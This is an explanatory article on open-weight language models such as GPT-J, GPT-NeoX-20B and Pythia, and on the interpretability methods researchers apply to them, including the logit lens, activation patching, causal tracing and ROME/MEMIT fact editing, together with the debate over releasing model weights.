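# Open model families and activation-hooking libraries for language model interpretability

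## What does a researcher need in order to study a language model from the inside?

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a language model produces its output by examining the numbers it computes between prompt and reply, and often by changing them to see what happens. For this they need a model whose internal numbers they can reach, and software such as TransformerLens or NNsight that reads and edits those numbers while the model runs. Companies that sell access to their models seldom expose these numbers, so academic work depends largely on models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model, whether or not the developer has published the training data. GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B and the Pythia models have long been standard objects of study. Researchers connected with the non-profit group EleutherAI trained all three on the Pile, a public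 collection of roughly 825 GiB of English text.

### The parts of a transformer

These models are transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Different models divide text differently. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum", according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026). The transformer looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token and sends these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-J has 28 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers, according to Hugging Face's *GPT-J* documentation.

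The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it through two kinds of component, attention heads and a feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns weights only to that position and earlier ones, takes a weighted sum of what it extracts from them, and adds the result to the stream. GPT-J has 16 heads in each layer, 448 in all. The MLP handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original width. The numbers between the two matrices are the layer's neurons, and GPT-J has 16,384 of them in each layer.

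Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) set out the standard arrangement in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. With $x^{l}_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, and $h$ running over the heads, it reads:

$$x^{\text{mid}}_i = x^{l-1}_i + \sum_h \text{Attn}^{l,h}(x^{l-1}_{\le i}), \qquad x^{l}_i = x^{\text{mid}}_i + \text{MLP}^{l}(x^{\text{mid}}_i)$$

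GPT-J runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so both take the same vector as input. The formula leaves out a normalisation step before each component, which rescales the vector to keep its numbers in a steady range. Because each component only adds to the vector, the vector after the last layer is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of every head and MLP block. A researcher can therefore work out how much each component contributed directly to a prediction.

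After the last layer, the model normalises the vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, $W_U$. This gives one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The model does this at every position, so a ten-token prompt yields ten predictions. To generate text, the program uses only the last prediction to choose a new token, appends that token to the prompt, and runs the model again.

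The entries of all these matrices are the model's parameters, or weights, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has. This number is a better guide to a model's cost than to its ability. Willison, in *Introducing Llama 3.1*, observed that Meta's new models with 8 and 70 billion parameters scored well above the Llama 3 models of the same sizes. Training sets the parameters through a long series of small corrections as the model predicts the next token in a large body of text. A base model has had only this training, while chat assistants start as base models and are trained further to follow instructions.

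### Recording and changing activations

An activation is a vector that a model computes internally for a given input, such as the residual stream after layer 12 at the third token. Unlike parameters, which stay the same from one prompt to the next, activations depend on the input. To record or replace an activation, a researcher attaches a hook, which is a function that runs when a chosen part of the model computes its result. Deliberately changing an activation during a run to see how the output changes is called an intervention.

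In an example from *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) run Llama-3.1-8B on the prompt "The truth is the" and use a hook to set three neurons in a middle layer to 10 at the last token. The model then continues with a word like "lie" instead of "truth".

### The logit lens

The simplest way to read an activation is to treat it as if it were the model's last. The logit lens takes the residual stream after a middle layer and applies the final normalisation (LN) and the unembedding to it, skipping all the layers in between. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), who use it as a standard tool in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, define it in one line:

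$$p^{l}_i = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{LN}(x^{l}_i)\big)$$

Applying a language model's output step to the activations at its last layer gives the model's real output. Applying it to an earlier layer gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020) introduced this method in *interpreting GPT*, using GPT-2. The earliest layers commonly gave nonsense, later ones gave words of roughly the right kind, and still later ones gave a good guess, often long before the last layer. In a passage that continues "an aut" with "oregressive", the middle layers favoured "oreceptor".

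The lens works because each layer adds a little to the same vector, which tends to keep the vector in the coordinate system that the unembedding expects. But nostalgebraist points out that a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and carry out exactly the same computation, and the lens would then produce gibberish. Ferrando and colleagues report that the lens does fail to produce plausible predictions on some models, and that researchers have responded by training a small correction for each layer. Lincroft and colleagues note that even when the reading is clear, later layers may overwrite the token that ranks first at layer 10, and information that the model goes on to use may never appear as a top-ranked token. The lens gives evidence of what an activation contains, but a researcher has to intervene on the activation to learn whether the model uses that information.

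### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the same activation from a run on another input. It takes three runs:

1. Run the model on a source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a target prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and note the answer, "Rome".
3. Run the target prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the saved one from the source run.

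If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. Ferrando and colleagues give the general form:

$$\text{effect} = d\Big(f(x),\; f\big(x \mid \text{do}(c = c(\tilde{x}))\big)\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the target prompt, $\tilde{x}$ the source prompt, $c$ the chosen activation and $f$ the model's output. "Do" means that the researcher sets the value by hand, and $d$ is a measure of difference, often the change in the gap between the logits for "Paris" and "Rome". Lincroft and colleagues apply both measurements to one example. At layer 20, over the token "Tower", the logit lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. Copying that one vector into the same layer of the run on the Colosseum prompt changes the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

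The choice of prompts determines what activation patching finds, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the parts of the model that deal with the landmark. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" finds the parts that track the language, and patching between "in the city of" and "in the country of" finds the parts that select which attribute to recall. Patching misses components that treat both prompts alike, even when the answer depends heavily on them. Zero ablation, a cruder alternative, replaces an activation with zeros and so disrupts everything it carries.

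The direction of the copy also matters. Suppose a model needs two heads together to answer correctly, and it succeeds on one prompt but fails on an altered version. Copying one head's activation from the successful run into the failed run restores nothing, because the other head is still wrong. Copying either head's activation from the failed run into the successful run breaks the answer, so this direction identifies both heads. If either head is enough alone, the results reverse. Heimersheim and Nanda treat copying into the failed run as a test of what is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and copying into the successful run as a test of what is necessary to maintain it. They add that other components sometimes compensate for a disabled one, in one measurement for about 70% of its effect, which makes an important head look minor.

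Researchers rarely run just one patch. Patching every layer at every token of an eight-token prompt takes 28 × 8 = 224 runs on GPT-J, or 3,584 if they patch each layer's 16 heads separately, for a single pair of prompts.

### What each level of access permits

Both measurements require the weights. How much more a researcher can learn depends on what else the developer has released. Each row of the table adds to the row above it.

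| What the researcher has | A question it makes answerable |
|---|---|
| A text interface only | Can any existing system do this task? |
| The final weights | Which activations decide between "Rome" and "Paris"? |
| Intermediate checkpoints | When in training did the model start to answer "Rome"? |
| The training data in known order | How often had the model met the Colosseum in its training text by then? |

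A single success through a text interface proves that the task is possible. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that it is hard to conclude more than this, because hidden instructions, filters and search tools may affect the replies, and the provider can change any of them. On one test of recognising prime numbers, results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Neither of those GPT-3.5 versions is still available, so nobody can repeat the work. Text replies also leave out the probabilities of words the model did not choose. To test whether a model understands that a sweater can be stuffed with leaves, but not with water, to make a pillow, a researcher needs to compare the probabilities of "leaves" and "water", and closed products do not supply probabilities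 for words of the researcher's choosing.

Open weights remove these obstacles. The researcher has a fixed version of the model and can see the full probability distribution and every activation. But a researcher can learn little about training from the weights alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that Meta's Llama models come with restrictive licences and code for running them, but without training code. If the training data is also private, a researcher who sees a model answer a test question correctly cannot check whether the question appeared in its training text.

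A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, and an intermediate checkpoint is one saved before training ended. With a series of them, a researcher can run the same patching experiment at many points in training and find when a change happened. The timing alone doesn't explain the change, because the model reads a great deal of text between one checkpoint and the next. The researcher can look up that text if the training data is available in the order the model received it. Michaelov and colleagues name Pythia, OLMo (from the Allen Institute for AI) and SmolLM (from Hugging Face) as the most open models, with public weights, data, training code and checkpoints.

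Training also depends on a seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the data. If a developer releases several runs that differ only in their seeds, a researcher can test whether a finding holds across runs of the same training recipe or appears in only one.

### Memory, and who can study what

Downloading a model is free. Running one requires enough memory on GPUs, the processors that do the computation, to hold all the weights at once. The amount is the number of parameters times the bytes that each one takes up. EleutherAI's *Transformer Math* gives four bytes for 32-bit numbers, two for 16-bit and one for 8-bit, with up to 20% on top during a run. At two bytes per parameter:

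| Model | Parameters | Weights | With 20% on top | 80 GB GPUs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 12 GB | 14 GB | 1 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 billion | 40 GB | 48 GB | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 810 GB | 972 GB | 13 |

The estimate holds up for GPT-J. The 16-bit files on EleutherAI's *gpt-j-6b* download page come to 12.1 GB, and Hugging Face says the model should fit on a 16 GB GPU. Storing fewer bits per weight helps with the largest models. Willison quotes Meta as saying it cut the 405-billion-parameter model from 16 to 8 bits so that it would run on a single server. This halves the storage for the weights to 405 GB, but it also rounds the numbers an interpretability researcher wants to examine.

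A researcher also needs space for saved activations. Storing GPT-J's residual stream after each of its 28 layers takes about 0.23 MB per token at two bytes per number, so a million tokens take about 229 GB, nearly twenty times the size of the model. Fine-tuning needs more memory than running the model. Hugging Face estimates that fine-tuning GPT-J takes at least four times the model's size, not counting activations, which is one reason researchers value existing checkpoints and models already trained with different seeds.

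A student with one good graphics card can study the internals of GPT-J, but a 405-billion-parameter model needs a cluster or a shared service that hosts the model and runs the researcher's code remotely. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues put the practical limit for a well-equipped laboratory at about 70 billion parameters. They also examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied small models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, even after much stronger open models had appeared. They suggest that engineering and infrastructure barriers partly explain why researchers kept to small models. Another reason is probably that small models are simpler to analyse and quicker to sweep. The six published analyses that Haklay and colleagues chose for their 2026 comparison also used mostly small models. Four used GPT-2,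 one used the 160-million-parameter Pythia, and the largest model in the set was LLaMA-7B.

Open models have kept growing. In 2026, The Next Web's *Nvidia is building a trillion-parameter open model* reported that a model of that size would still be smaller than China's largest. At two bytes each, a trillion parameters take up 2,000 GB, which would fill 25 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, before overhead.

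## Which open models first let outsiders study networks of several billion parameters?

Until 2021, GPT-2 was the largest GPT-style model whose internals outsiders could usefully study. Its biggest version has 1.5 billion parameters in 48 layers. OpenAI published the weights but not the roughly 40 GB of web text used for training. GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, has up to 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI offered it only through a paid API. EleutherAI began as an attempt to reproduce GPT-3 in the open. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded it in July 2020 as a Discord server, according to EleutherAI's account.

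### From GPT-Neo to GPT-NeoX-20B

OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training text, so the volunteers assembled their own, the Pile, and posted a paper describing it on 1 January 2021. They then trained GPT-Neo, in versions of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on Google's TPU processors. In a history of its first year, EleutherAI (2021) says it regarded these models as practice and left them in storage for months. It released them on 21 March 2021 and was surprised by how many people wanted them.

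GPT-J-6B followed in June. Aran Komatsuzaki proposed the project and chose the configuration, and Ben Wang wrote a new codebase, Mesh Transformer JAX. Komatsuzaki reported in the announcement that training took about five weeks on TPUs lent by Google. GPT-J's Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use and modify it. EleutherAI's description of the model lists a score of 69.7% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, against 51.2% for GPT-2 and 62.2% for the larger GPT-Neo. OpenAI had reported 70.3% for a GPT-3 of 6.7 billion parameters. That last comparison is inexact because the test set-ups differed, but outsiders now had a model about as good as a mid-sized GPT-3, along with its training data.

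GPT-NeoX-20B came out in February 2022, also under Apache 2.0 according to noze's *GPT-NeoX and GPT-J*. The model has 44 layers, each with 64 attention heads, and uses vectors of 6,144 numbers. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) report in *GPT-NeoX-20B* that they trained it on 96 GPUs. They believed it was the largest model of its kind with public weights. Meta had released models of up to 13 billion parameters. An 11-billion-parameter Megatron model was also available, but its published code did not work. Black and colleagues also released checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps of the 150,000-step training run.

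Meta released OPT in May 2022, and BigScience, a collaboration that included EleutherAI members, released BLOOM in July. The largest version of each has about 175 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, each model's weights take up about 350 GB, so few university groups could run them.

### Rotary position embeddings

GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B handle word order differently from GPT-2, which matters to anyone studying their internals. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's vector before the first layer, so the residual stream contains position information from the start. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B instead use rotary embeddings, which add position information inside the attention heads.

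A head decides how much position $m$ should draw from position $n$ by computing a query from the vector at $m$ and a key from the vector at $n$, then taking their dot product. Rotary embeddings insert a rotation between the two:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,x_m^{T}W_q^{T}W_k\,x_n \quad\longrightarrow\quad \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,x_m^{T}W_q^{T}\,R_{(n-m)}\,W_k\,x_n$$

Here $W_q$ and $W_k$ are the head's query and key matrices and $d$ is the number of rotated dimensions. The matrix $R_{(n-m)}$ groups those dimensions into pairs and rotates pair $i$ through the angle $(n-m)\,\theta_i$, where $\theta_i = 10000^{-2i/d}$. The software rotates each query through $m\theta_i$ and each key through $n\theta_i$. Because the dot product of two vectors depends on the angle between them, the rotations affect it only through the distance $n-m$. The first pair rotates by one radian per token and later pairs rotate far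 more slowly, which gives the head both a fine and a coarse measure of distance. Both models rotate only a quarter of each head's dimensions, 64 of 256 in GPT-J and 24 of 96 in GPT-NeoX-20B. In Black and colleagues' early experiments, this gave the best balance of quality and speed.

The change affects patching between prompts of different lengths. If a researcher copies an early-layer vector from position 5 of one GPT-2 run into position 9 of another, the copy includes the learned vector for position 5. In GPT-J, the copied vector contains only the positional information that earlier attention heads have written into it. A saved key encodes its own position only if it was saved after the rotation, so a researcher comparing keys has to know whether the hook comes before or after that step.

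### Attention and feed-forward blocks in parallel

The other difference is that GPT-NeoX-20B, like GPT-J, runs attention and the MLP in parallel, while in GPT-2 the MLP reads the stream after attention has added to it. Writing LN for normalisation and FF for the MLP, the output of one layer is:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{GPT-2:}\quad & x + \text{Attn}(\text{LN}_1(x)) + \text{FF}\big(\text{LN}_2(x + \text{Attn}(\text{LN}_1(x)))\big)\\
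\text{GPT-J:}\quad & x + \text{Attn}(\text{LN}_1(x)) + \text{FF}(\text{LN}_1(x))\\
\text{GPT-NeoX-20B:}\quad & x + \text{Attn}(\text{LN}_1(x)) + \text{FF}(\text{LN}_2(x))
\end{aligned}$$

The two blocks run side by side to speed up training. When a model is split across many processors, the processors have to exchange and sum their partial results at every addition to the stream. This design merges two exchanges into one. Black and colleagues report that it raised training throughput by 15% in Wang's codebase, with similar loss early in training.

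The second normalisation in GPT-NeoX-20B was a mistake. The team meant attention and the MLP to share one, as they do in GPT-J, and noticed the mistake when training was too far along to restart. Small-scale experiments afterwards showed no difference in performance. It makes a small difference to researchers, because each normalisation has its own learned scale and offset, so attention and the MLP start from the same vector but receive differently rescaled versions of it.

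The parallel layout has larger consequences for interventions. GPT-J's residual stream has no intermediate state between attention and MLP, so tools that read or patch this state in GPT-2 cannot do so in GPT-J. Patching an attention head in layer 10 of GPT-J also cannot affect any MLP before layer 11, whereas in GPT-2 it can affect the MLP in layer 10. This makes a head's direct effect easier to isolate in GPT-J, because the patch does not also change the output of the MLP in the same layer.

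The layout also shortens the longest possible chain of components in which each uses the output of the one before it. GPT-2's largest version can chain 96 components, two in each of its 48 layers. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B can chain only one per layer, for a total of 28 and 44. The same layer number, or even the same fraction of the model's depth, therefore need not mean the same amount of processing in GPT-2 and GPT-J.

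### Finding and editing single facts

Researchers soon used these models to study where a language model stores facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed a form of activation patching called causal tracing. They ran a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" normally, then ran it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", instead of using a second prompt. The noise usually stopped the model from giving the right answer. They then restored activations from the normal run one at a time to see which brought "Seattle" back.

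Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2's largest version predicted correctly, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single vector at the last token of the subject's name, around layer 15, raised it to 15.0%. MLPs accounted for most of the recovery at that token. Restoring ten consecutive MLP outputs gained up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for ten attention outputs. Results for GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B were similar, with MLPs again prominent at the subject's last token, but attention in the first few layers mattered more than in GPT-2. Meng and colleagues suggest that these models may store more in their attention weights, or that having fewer layers forces them to combine the words of a name sooner.

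They then tested the idea by changing the weights. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second matrix of an MLP, $W$, as a table that maps keys to values. The key $k_*$ is the pattern of neuron activations at the last token of the subject, averaged over 50 random lead-ins. To find the value $v_*$, the method searches for an MLP output that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing how it completes "Space Needle is a". The edit is:

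$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The researchers use a sample of Wikipedia text to estimate the matrix $C$, which records which patterns of neuron activity are common. Using $C$ reduces the effect of the change on those patterns, to preserve other facts.

To score the edits, they built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements, and tried 2,000 of them on GPT-J one at a time. After an edit with ROME, GPT-J gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 99.9% of cases, or 99.1% when the question was reworded. On questions about similar subjects, it preferred the right answer 78.9% of the time, down from 83.0% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer matched ROME on the edited fact, but GPT-J then preferred the right answer on only 10.3% of the questions about similar subjects.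 The scores measure which of two answers the model ranks higher, an easier test than producing the new answer unprompted.

Meng and colleagues took successful edits at the layers picked out by causal tracing as evidence that the facts are stored there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) undermines that inference. It found that editing a layer far from where tracing places a fact can overwrite it, and that tracing gave no insight into which MLP layer would be best to edit. In one variant of the editing task, the tracing results did relate to success, but the choice of layer was still a far better predictor. This is probably because all layers add to the same residual stream, so many of them could supply a new answer regardless of which one supplied the old one. ROME shows that a middle MLP can hold a fact, but not that the model originally stored it there.

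### Editing thousands of facts

ROME changes one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, found that as edits accumulated, its scores on GPT-J began to fall by 32 edits. Their replacement, MEMIT, spreads each change over several layers. They chose the MLPs in layers 3 to 8 based on causal tracing of 501 facts that GPT-J predicted correctly.

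For each new fact, MEMIT first finds the vector that the residual stream would need to hold at the end of layer 8 for the model to give the new answer. It then works upwards from layer 3. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. After each step the method runs the facts through the model again, because a changed layer alters the activations of every layer above it. The change to one layer's matrix is:

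$$\Delta = R\,K^{T}\,(C_0 + KK^{T})^{-1}$$

The columns of $K$ are the keys of all the new facts, and $R$ holds the differences between the desired values and the layer's current outputs. $C_0$ is the counterpart of ROME's matrix $C$, multiplied by about 15,000 to protect what the model already stores. MEMIT allows a small error in each of its thousands of new values, unlike ROME, which fits its one new value exactly.

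The table gives CounterFact scores in percent. In the rows with 10,000 edits, ROME made them one after another and MEMIT made them together.

| Model and number of edits | Method | Prefers the new answer | Same, question reworded | Similar subjects still right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, none | – | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| GPT-J, 10,000 | ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| GPT-J, 10,000 | MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
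| GPT-NeoX-20B, none | – | 16.8 | 18.3 | 81.6 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B, 10,000 | MEMIT | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 |

ROME's scores of about 50% are chance level for a choice between two answers. MEMIT also kept GPT-J's writing almost as fluent as it was before the edits. Fine-tuning on the same 10,000 facts scored well on the edited facts but badly damaged the model's ability to write. The edits took about seven and a half hours. GPT-J fitted on one 48 GB GPU, while GPT-NeoX-20B needed two.

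A batch of 10,000 edits is a favourable case because the method can balance all the facts together. Model maintainers would more often add facts as they learn them. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested this by applying MEMIT to GPT-J repeatedly, with facts from a random set of 2,000. Some edits failed from the start, the model got steadily worse on neighbouring facts, and it gradually forgot earlier edits before a sudden collapse. MEMIT still held up better than ROME, which lost almost three times as many of its earlier edits.

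The settings do not carry over between models either. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) still tested on GPT-J, using MEMIT's original layers 3 to 8. For Meta's LLaMA, it edited layers 5 to 10 instead and cut the protective multiplier from 15,000 to 4,000.

### Arithmetic and the contents of the Pile

Open training data let Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) test, in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, whether GPT-J multiplies numbers better when it has seen them more often. They counted how often each whole number of up to six digits appears in the Pile, GPT-J's training data. They gave the model 5,000 problems of the form "What is 24 times 18?", each preceded by up to 16 solved examples, and averaged the results over five choices of examples. A system that had learned to multiply should do about as well on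 23 as on 24, but GPT-J's accuracy on the two differed by more than 20 percentage points.

They measured the gap between accuracy on the tenth of first numbers that occur most often in the Pile and accuracy on the tenth that occur least often. With two solved examples, GPT-J got 35.9% of the multiplications right overall, and the gap was 77.6 points. It must have solved more than three quarters of the problems with the most common first numbers and less than a quarter of those with the rarest. Even the rare numbers occur in the Pile on the order of a million times. On addition, it got 88.2% right, with a gap of 16.8 points. The smaller GPT-Neo models were less accurate, and their correct answers were also concentrated on common numbers.

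Converting decades to years was an exception. With eight examples, GPT-J was almost perfect and the gap disappeared. The task requires only adding a zero, so the model may have learned a rule that works for any number, though Razeghi and colleagues acknowledge that they may have counted the wrong terms.

The researchers make no causal claim. Common numbers may also be easier ones. Ten and 20 are frequent and simple to multiply by, so even a person with no memory of the Pile would show some gap. This explanation is less convincing for 23 and 24. A causal test would have to change how often numbers appear in the training text and retrain the model.

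Black and colleagues expected the same link with frequency in their own model, GPT-NeoX-20B. That model and GPT-J beat comparable GPT-3 and Meta models on arithmetic, and the team suspected that the mathematics in the Pile was responsible. They expected the link in the GPT-3 and Meta models too, but could not check because the developers had not released the training data.

### The argument over release

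All these studies required published weights, and in 2021 publishing them was a disputed choice. OpenAI at first withheld the full GPT-2 in 2019, citing the risk of misuse. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended that decision. It challenged the common assumption that access to AI is good in itself, and argued that as AI systems become more powerful, how people use them matters more. A program that writes long, coherent paragraphs could help people flood the internet with falsehoods.

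EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* argued for release on safety grounds. Interpretability work needs the weights, and some abilities appear only in large models, so researchers without access to large models cannot study how they might become dangerous. EleutherAI considered models of GPT-3's size a safe place to start because GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe. It said it would not release a model of unprecedented scale, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what such a system might do.

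On misuse, EleutherAI argued that more than 99% of the damage was done when OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper, because the paper showed that scaling up a simple recipe was enough. It named six other efforts that had already built very large models, and concluded that delaying a release would not stop a determined, well-funded group but would keep academics from studying the problem and developing defences. Leahy told VentureBeat that the price of convincing fake content would keep falling whether or not EleutherAI released a model.

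This reply is strong for rich adversaries but weaker for poor ones, because a spammer who could never train a model can still download one. EleutherAI responded by assuming, without offering data, that the most dangerous 1% of actors cause more than 99% of the harm. It added that troll farms were already cheap. If many small abusers caused most of the harm, free weights would matter more than the group assumed. Jack Clark, a former policy director at OpenAI, did not accept every argument but praised the group for explaining its reasons. In *Import AI 253*, he contrasted this with Google, which had supplied computing power without explaining why.

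When GPT-NeoX-20B came out, Black and colleagues added that those who wanted to keep large models private were not proposing to stop using them, and that companies and governments were far more likely than individuals to cause large-scale harm. They also wrote that their case for making the model public "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release", because the leading laboratories already had stronger models and would gain little from this one.

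Later research supports the part of the argument about access. Black and colleagues could already point to the logit lens and causal tracing, both first tried on GPT-2, as work that public weights had made possible. But Meng and colleagues warned that the editing method they developed in this research could let someone plant false information in a model, and anyone who can download the weights can try it.

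### Two models, but not one model at two sizes

GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B share a layout and a source of training text, and it is tempting to treat them as a small and a large version of one model. Black and colleagues advise against it. In their graphs they join the two with a dashed line, because the models differ in much more than size:

| | GPT-J-6B | GPT-NeoX-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Codebase | Mesh Transformer JAX | GPT-NeoX, built on Megatron and DeepSpeed |
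| Tokenizer | GPT-2's | New, built from the Pile |
| Training tokens | 402 billion | About 472 billion |
| Training steps | 383,500 | 150,000 |
| Tokens per step | About 1 million | About 3.15 million |
| Numbers per attention head | 256 | 96 |
| Normalisations per layer | One | Two |

Differences between tokenizers complicate comparisons between these models. GPT-2's tokenizer treats a word at the start of a text differently from the same word after a space, while GPT-NeoX-20B's treats both alike. GPT-NeoX-20B's tokenizer also has single tokens for runs of up to 24 spaces, so computer code takes fewer tokens. The same prompt can therefore have a different number of tokens in each model, and the last token of a name, where causal tracing finds the strongest effects, may be a different piece of the word. The token totals in the table are also in different units.

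After 10,000 MEMIT edits, GPT-J gave the new fact in response to reworded prompts 88.6% of the time, and GPT-NeoX-20B did so 82.2% of the time. Larger models might be harder to edit, but the gap could equally come from GPT-NeoX-20B's narrower attention heads, or from differences in the tokenizer, the amount of training or the choice of layers to edit. These two models alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. EleutherAI later built Pythia so that its models would differ in size and as little else as possible.

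## What must a family of models share before its sizes can be compared?

When two models differ in training text, data order and tokenizer as well as in size, a researcher cannot attribute a difference in their internals to size. A model trained on more text about landmarks may recall them differently whatever its size, and a model may recall a fact more reliably if that fact appeared near the end of training.

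Adding more models to a comparison of sizes does not help if the training setup changes along with the size. EleutherAI released its early models roughly in order of size, from GPT-Neo through GPT-J to GPT-NeoX-20B, and changed the codebase, tokenizer and data order along the way. Any difference between these models could therefore come from their size or from the changes in training setup. Researchers often treated them as one family anyway because they had nothing better.

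### Three requirements

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2023) lists three properties that a model suite, a set of models of different sizes from one recipe, needs to support this kind of research. Public access means anyone can download the models and their training text. Training provenance means the developer releases intermediate checkpoints, trains every size on the same data in the same order, and documents the process well enough to link each checkpoint to the exact text the model had been trained on by then. Consistency across scale means the sizes span several orders of magnitude and follow one set of design decisions, close to common practice for large models.

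They found no existing suite that met all three requirements. They counted each suite's checkpoints by the model with the fewest, because a researcher comparing sizes needs checkpoints for every size.

| Suite | Sizes | Fewest checkpoints | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4, from 124M to 1.5B | 1 | OpenAI kept the training text private |
| GPT-3 | 4, up to an estimated 175B | 1 | Paid interface only, with limits on research |
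| GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX | 6, from 125M to 20B | 30 | Different code, tokenizers and data order |
| OPT | 9, from 125M to 175B | 2 | Meta kept the training text private |
| T5 (Google) | 5, from 60M to 11B | 1 | Google released code to rebuild the data, which others later ran |
| BLOOM | 5, from 560M to 176B | 8 | Data only on application, and small differences in order |

BLOOM nearly met the data-order requirement. Its developers mostly used one known order, but when a training run became unstable, they returned to an earlier checkpoint and skipped the text that had caused the problem. They did not document which text each model missed. The Pythia paper set these requirements and introduced a suite built to meet them, so Pythia's pass is unsurprising, but the paper also marked down EleutherAI's own earlier models.

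### One recipe at eight sizes

Pythia has 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained each size once on the Pile and once on a deduplicated copy. It made the copy by removing documents whose estimated similarity to another document exceeded 0.87, which cut the Pile from about 300 billion tokens to 207 billion. All the models use GPT-NeoX-20B's tokenizer, run attention and MLP layers in parallel, and apply rotary embeddings to a quarter of each head's dimensions.

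Unlike many earlier models, Pythia models have untied embeddings, meaning that they use one matrix to look up the vector for each input token and another as the unembedding. Some developers use a single matrix for both to save memory. Biderman and colleagues chose separate matrices because earlier work suggested that this makes interpretability easier. One plausible reason is that a single matrix gives each token the same vector as input and as output. A researcher who found that vector in the residual stream could then not easily tell whether the model was keeping track of a word it had read or preparing to predict it.

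At each training step, the model reads 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens and then adjusts its weights once. Over the whole run this comes to:

$$1{,}024 \times 2{,}048 = 2{,}097{,}152 \text{ tokens per step}, \qquad 2{,}097{,}152 \times 143{,}000 = 299{,}892{,}736{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

This is just under one pass through the standard Pile and about one and a half passes through the deduplicated copy. EleutherAI saved each model before training began (step 0), at ten early steps that double from 1 to 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000:

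$$1 + 10 + 143 = 154 \text{ checkpoints}$$

At two bytes per parameter, the full set of checkpoints takes up about 22 GB for one 70M model and about 3.6 TB for one 12B model. The early checkpoints are close together because a model changes quickly at the start. After step 1,000, checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart, which can be too far. *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints* retrained the 160M model and saved it every 50 steps, because the released checkpoints were too far apart to show one early change in behaviour.

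EleutherAI also published the training text as tokens, with a script that rebuilds the batches. Given a first and last step, the script returns the token sequences the model read between them. Counting how often the Colosseum had come up by step 5,000 would mean searching about 10.5 billion tokens. The project's README, reproduced on the software directory Ecosyste.ms, explains the format. Each row has 2,049 tokens, one more than the model reads, because the extra token is the correct answer for the model's last prediction. Documents are joined with a marker between them, so a row can begin in the middle of an article, and a name and the fact about it can fall into different rows.

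The shared order also lets researchers experiment by loading a checkpoint, changing one thing in the remaining text and continuing training. Biderman and colleagues did this when they replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones near the end of the run.

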